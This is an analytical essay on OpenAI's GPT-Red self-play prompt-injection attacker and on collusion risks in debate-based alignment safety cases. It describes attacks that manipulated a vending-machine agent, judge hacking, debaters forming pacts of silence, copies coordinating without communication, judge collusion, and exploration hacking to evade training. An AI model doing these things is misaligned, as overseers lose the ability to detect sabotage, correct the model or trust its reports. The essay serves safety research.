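The program that decides who won can also be wrong. One of OpenAI's attackers specialised in short messages that exploited ambiguities in the task's rules or in the reward function, which is judge hacking by the attacker. Checking that an attack stays within its permitted place does not prevent this, because the program makes the mistake later, when it scores the defender's response.

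### Many defenders that keep learning

In preliminary runs with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders, including its most robust earlier models. This gives the attacker more reason to adapt to each defender. As an invented example, suppose one fixed attack works 90% of the time on one defender but 10% of the time on each of two others, while studying each defender first works 70% of the time on all three. Repeating the fixed attack is best against the first defender alone, but it averages only about 37% across all three, so the attacker does better by adapting.

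To test whether attacks were specific to particular defenders, OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned the weaknesses of particular models. The defenders had fixed weights, so variety among opponents can apparently produce specialised attacks even when the opponents are not learning.

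OpenAI also ran smaller experiments on direct injections in which both players learned. The attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a type of attack, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so the attacker did not forget old skills, which Irving and colleagues had feared opposed players might do. When only the attacker learned, it improved mainly against the opponent it trained with, did worse against unfamiliar ones and was more likely to repeat itself.

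OpenAI also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model with fixed weights, the same kind of model that could test and revise its attacks, and an attacker that was also learning. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to direct injections they had not seen.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI recreated a public competition in which people had tried to plant indirect injections, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Training explains only part of the difference, because GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI started from when training GPT-Red, also did much better than the people when it could test its attacks. With one attempt and no access to the defender, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people. GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 in either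 case. OpenAI also cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress at first on ten data-theft tasks outside GPT-Red's training, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

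### How robust the defenders became

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before mixing its attacks into GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not a player in GPT-Red's self-play. OpenAI split one large set of attacks, using the weaker half for training and keeping the stronger half for testing. The two models have separate weights, partly to keep GPT-Red's skills out of public products.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, on older tests of injections through search and other tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a later model that OpenAI trained with a scaled-up version of the same approach. The table combines these results with those for GPT-Red's own attacks and shows the share of attacks each model resisted.

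| Attacks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | – | 99.95% | 99.99% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | – | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| One family of direct injections found by an early version | 5.2% | 95.9% | – |
| Search and function-calling tests | 42.3% | 91.0% | – |

The two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were slightly more robust than Sol to indirect prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, and notes that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own tests, not the chance of a breach in a real product.

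GPT-5.6 resisted fewer attacks when the attacks were harder or the tasks less familiar. Its resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89% on the strongest attacks, on datasets that OpenAI had kept out of its robustness training, and on coding tasks, which that training did not cover at all. But it resisted every human-written attack from the public competition, once OpenAI had corrected one grading mistake.

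In outside testing, the security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The estimate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Average success rates can hide this risk. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, so an agent that faces persistent attackers needs a very low failure rate. Astra was tested with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for the whole improvement.

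OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 did not become more robust by refusing more requests or losing other abilities. One would hope for this result from rewarding defenders for finishing their tasks, but GPT-5.6 also trained on a wide range of ordinary tasks, which would help preserve its abilities under any reward scheme.

### What can be credited to the payoff

These results are strong evidence that a large self-play programme can make models more robust to prompt injection. They provide little evidence about asymmetric rewards, because GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.1 differ in much more than the rewards behind their adversarial training. The paper dates the first use of GPT-Red's precursors to GPT-5.2, while the announcement dates it to GPT-5.3. On an older test of injections through connected apps, robustness jumped from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2. If the announcement is right, that jump came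 before any of this training.

Comparing types of attack does not show whether opposed rewards work better. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct injections, where the rewards were often symmetric, and on 3.77% of indirect ones, where they were usually asymmetric. But direct injections involve short conversations with rules that a program can check, while indirect ones can come at any point in a long task with many tools. OpenAI also found Sol about as easy to jailbreak as its recent predecessors, although the rewards for jailbreaks were opposed too. However, GPT-Red had practised jailbreaks less, and OpenAI used it to supply GPT-5.6 with prompt injections.

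The most controlled experiments used direct injections and compared learning attackers with fixed ones. They support updating both players and, if anything, support doing so in games that are close to zero-sum. The single-defender runs support using a varied population of opponents. OpenAI did not report a run that changed the payoff but kept the tasks, defenders, validity checks and computing power the same.

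A training run could give one attacker GPT-Red's current reward and another attacker 1 minus the defender's reward. If the validity checks reliably rejected sabotage, the second attacker could not gain reward by making the task impossible, and the two rewards would differ mainly when a defender abandoned a task it could have finished. The second attacker would then be rewarded for finding harmless text that looks dangerous enough to make the defender stop. GPT-Red earns nothing for finding such text, although a defender could benefit from training on it.

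## Collusion between players with opposed rewards

Researchers often give players opposed rewards because they expect this to prevent collusion. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how much could depend on that expectation being correct. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because some of the evidence it needs does not exist yet.

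### From a zero-sum game to an honest model

The sketch concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, does work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

They train the agent with prover-estimator debate, which is zero-sum, and keep training it during deployment with debates about its answers and actions. The argument for safety rests on four claims:

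| Claim | Main support | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where no other strategy would earn either of them much more | Rewards have levelled off, and the debaters have not left better strategies untried | Debaters withhold arguments that would win |
| Near such an equilibrium, the model is rarely wrong | Proofs about the protocol and tests of the judge | The judge, a model that imitates people, sides with a debater |
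| The error rate stays low during deployment | Continued training by debate | Debaters spare each other in debates about real work |
| A model with that error rate cannot do unacceptable harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and each run is short | Copies of the agent coordinate across runs |

Buhl and colleagues discuss all of these dangers except the danger that debaters will spare each other during deployment. That danger follows from using the same kind of debate to check real work.

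An example with invented numbers shows why coordination across runs matters. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, one action in 1,000 is bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least ten in one run is about one in ten million. If the agent can build on its errors from 20 runs, the chance of at least ten in total is more than 99%. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from building on earlier errors, but the agent might interfere with the reset. The errors also may not be independent. UK AISI, the government institute where most of the sketch's authors worked, warns in its research agenda that a sufficiently advanced model could choose when to make them.

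### Why a pact gains nothing

When two players' rewards are opposed, no joint plan can increase both rewards within one debate. Taking turns to win doesn't help either, because the players' average rewards still add up to the same number. In the zero-sum debates that Kovařík and Carey analyse, any shift in the judge's estimate either raises one debater's reward and lowers the other's, or changes neither.

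To see why that exception matters, suppose each debater has given a wrong answer and knows of a flaw in the other's answer. Each cell in this invented example gives the first debater's reward, then the second's.

| | Second stays silent | Second exposes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| First stays silent | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| First exposes the flaw | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both debaters get 0.5 whether they both stay silent about the flaw or both expose it, so a pact of silence leaves them no better or worse off if both keep it. The pact fails because each debater can earn 0.4 more by exposing the flaw, whatever the other does.

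### Debaters that want something else

The argument assumes that the debaters care only about the reward. Holland and colleagues write a debater's utility as its reward for the task plus a weight times some other objective. Let w be the value each debater places on something that happens only if both stay silent, such as misleading the overseer. Joint silence is then worth 0.5 + w to each debater.

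If w is above 0.4, joint silence is a Nash equilibrium, because a debater who spoke up would lose more than it gained. If w is between 0 and 0.4, the debaters are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both prefer joint silence to joint exposure but each does better by speaking up.

A reader commenting on the forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* compared the debaters to prisoners. If a state made two prisoners argue before a third, the reader argued, all three might prefer escape to any prize in the game and help one another escape. Buhl and colleagues take no position on how likely training is to give a model such goals, but they want a safety case that would hold even if it did.

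Repeated play makes smaller values of w dangerous. If w is zero, repetition changes nothing, because the rewards still add up to a constant over any number of debates. But suppose w is positive, each debate has probability p of being followed by another, and both debaters stay silent until one of them speaks, after which they always speak. Keeping the pact is then worthwhile if:

w ≥ 0.4 × (1 − p)

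For w = 0.1, p has to be at least 75%. For w = 0.01, it has to be at least 97.5%.

Collusion across debates works only if the debaters care about later debates and can tell what happened in earlier ones. Training usually rewards each debate separately, which is why Demski argued that players in a prisoner's dilemma will learn to defect.

Copies of one model, however, may not need a shared history to collude. If a debater expects its copy to make the same choice it does, it may compare 0.5 + w for joint silence with 0.5 for joint exposure, and prefer silence whenever w is positive. Buhl and colleagues worry that separate runs of the same agent could coordinate in this way without communicating. The same reasoning could apply to two copies in a debate.

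### Different stand-ins for winning

Training may also teach a debater to pursue something that accompanied winning, rather than winning itself. A commenter on Kovařík's 2020 post imagined two debaters that each want as much voltage as possible in their own wire. The judge rewards the winner by sending one volt down its wire. Both debaters would gain if they persuaded the judge to connect both wires to a high-voltage supply, even though their goals seem opposed.

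In another of the commenter's examples, the debaters learn different goals. Whenever the judge rewards a debater in training, a finger presses that debater's button and current flows through the wire beneath it. Because the two always happen together, a debater could learn to care about either one. One debater might want a finger on its button, while its opponent wants no current under that button. If they persuade the judge to cut the wire and then press the button, both get what they want.

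The commenter thought debate could still work if both debaters learned the same stand-in. The voltage example shows that this is not always enough, because the debaters in it have the same kind of goal and can still both gain.

Kovařík replied that any advanced AI might try to obtain its reward by such means, with or without an opponent. He thought developers should solve that problem before using debate, rather than rely on one debater to block the other's attempts. That is sensible, but it means opposed rewards protect only against plans that stay within the rules of the game.

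### Different beliefs

Two players with exactly opposite goals can still agree on a plan if they disagree about what it will do. Kovařík accepted this point and gave an example in which you believe something is chocolate, while I hate you and believe it is poison, so we are both happy for you to eat it.

In a debate, the players might agree to let the verdict depend on a side issue that each believes it has a 0.7 probability of winning. Their expected rewards then add up to 1.4, although their actual rewards will total 1. Both would steer the judge towards the side issue, even if other evidence would settle the original question better.

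Such a disagreement may not survive reflection, because a careful debater would treat its opponent's enthusiasm for the side issue as a reason to doubt its own chances. The plan is most likely to last if the two debaters started with different assumptions about the world.

Kovařík expected most of these cases to disappear if the debaters were copies of each other. Copies are also more likely to have learned the same proxy for winning. Using copies therefore reduces the risk from different goals and beliefs, but it makes coordination without communication easier because copies are especially good at predicting each other.

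### A judge who takes part

Opposed rewards set the two debaters against each other but give neither a way to correct the judge. If the judge always favours one debater's wrong answers, the other can object, but the judge decides whether the objection succeeds.

The judge in the sketch is a model trained to imitate human judgement. Buhl and colleagues consider that it might deliberately misrepresent that judgement, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. They suggest testing whether the judge can deceive in this way, but leave open whether these tests could reassure anyone about a very capable judge.

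In a reply on the forum version, one author said the sketch does little to address collusion with the judge. The author expected the judge to be much less capable than the debaters, because it only has to match people in a narrow field. A weaker judge is less likely to pursue its own plan, but it may be easier to fool, as Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge was.

### Evidence that training explored enough

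The same author gave a more detailed reply to the worry that debaters might collude. A debater that deliberately leaves a flaw unmentioned could have earned more reward by mentioning it. So if developers can verify that no untried strategy would earn much more, they have some evidence that the debaters are not withholding flaws to help each other. Buhl and colleagues call such evidence an exploration guarantee.

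In the example above, each debater gives up 0.4 in reward by keeping the pact of silence, so a guarantee that no other strategy would raise a debater's reward by more than 0.05 rules out the pact. The developers would not have to know what the debaters want or define scheming. The guarantee also rules out collusion between debaters with outside interests, different stand-ins or different beliefs, provided that at least one of them gives up a noticeable amount of reward by colluding.

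Rare collusion is harder to rule out. If the debaters stay silent about flaws in only 1% of debates, each gives up an average of 0.004, so a guarantee with a margin of 0.05 would not rule it out.

A guarantee also doesn't cover hidden aims that a model can pursue while losing little or no reward, like Alice's slow leak of information in Holland and colleagues' example. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a separate problem and calls for methods that make a model choose among equally good answers without favouring any hidden aim.

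### Why nobody has such a guarantee

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only behavior that a model tries. Suppose a debater would expose a certain kind of flaw only once in a million debates. Over 100,000 training debates, there is about a 90% chance that it never exposes one, so training never reinforces doing so, even though it would have earned a higher reward. The debater's reward levels off, just as it would if the debater had found its best strategy.

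Exploration hacking occurs when a model avoids a well-rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. This can make debate fail even if every strategy that earns the maximum reward is safe, because training may never reach one of those strategies.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for untried strategies. For example, developers could generate many answers with a model they trust and see whether the best ones earn more reward than the debater's. This gives only a lower limit on how well the debater could have done, and a trusted model that is weaker than the debater may miss the same flaws.

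Another test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence that she had not been holding back. But if Bob is avoiding the attacks that would beat her, he may not find them during further training either.

Buhl and colleagues expect that a solution will need new ways of examining a model's internal workings. Existing learning theory offers little help because, according to UK AISI's agenda, it can show that training gets close to the best result only under convexity, a mathematical condition that neural networks do not meet. Convexity rules out getting stuck on a solution that is merely better than its neighbours.

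Slow learning on a suspicious topic does not prove that debaters are cooperating. In a 2026 experiment by Brown, Kirch and colleagues, debaters told to underperform recovered more slowly on the affected topic but did not agree with each other more there.

A commenter on the forum version argued that a complete guarantee would be almost as hard to obtain as alignment itself. Suppose a model knows a password that the overseer could check but would never guess. A complete guarantee would have to ensure that training makes the model reveal the password and anything else it knows that the overseer could verify. A method that could do this would already have made the model try to tell the overseer what it knows. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so developers would struggle to tell when training had come close enough to the best strategy.

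This is a strong objection to any guarantee meant to cover models of every ability. The commenter thought it was very doable to handle some cases of exploration hacking up to some level of capability. Developers also don't need to extract everything a model knows to rule out a pact, because they only need the debaters to reveal flaws in the answers under debate. Some of those flaws may still be as hard to find by trial and error as the password.

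### Silence under shared rewards

When both debaters are rewarded for the judge's satisfaction, each can earn more by staying silent about a flaw or agreeing on a wrong answer than by objecting. They can then learn to stay silent even if they have no outside goal, no history of past debates and no understanding with each other.

Better exploration makes this worse. A debater that stays silent under opposed rewards misses reward it could have earned, which a test could in principle detect. Under this shared reward, silence already earns the most reward, so thorough training is more likely to find it, and an exploration guarantee would only confirm that the debaters had nothing to gain by speaking. Buhl and colleagues note more generally that exploration need not improve a model's behaviour if the reward function is bad.

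A shared reward based on ground truth, such as the utility that Chen and colleagues define for collaborative debate, would not have this problem. Leaving out a useful fact would lower both players' rewards, so evidence of thorough exploration would again be a reason to think that the players aren't withholding such facts.
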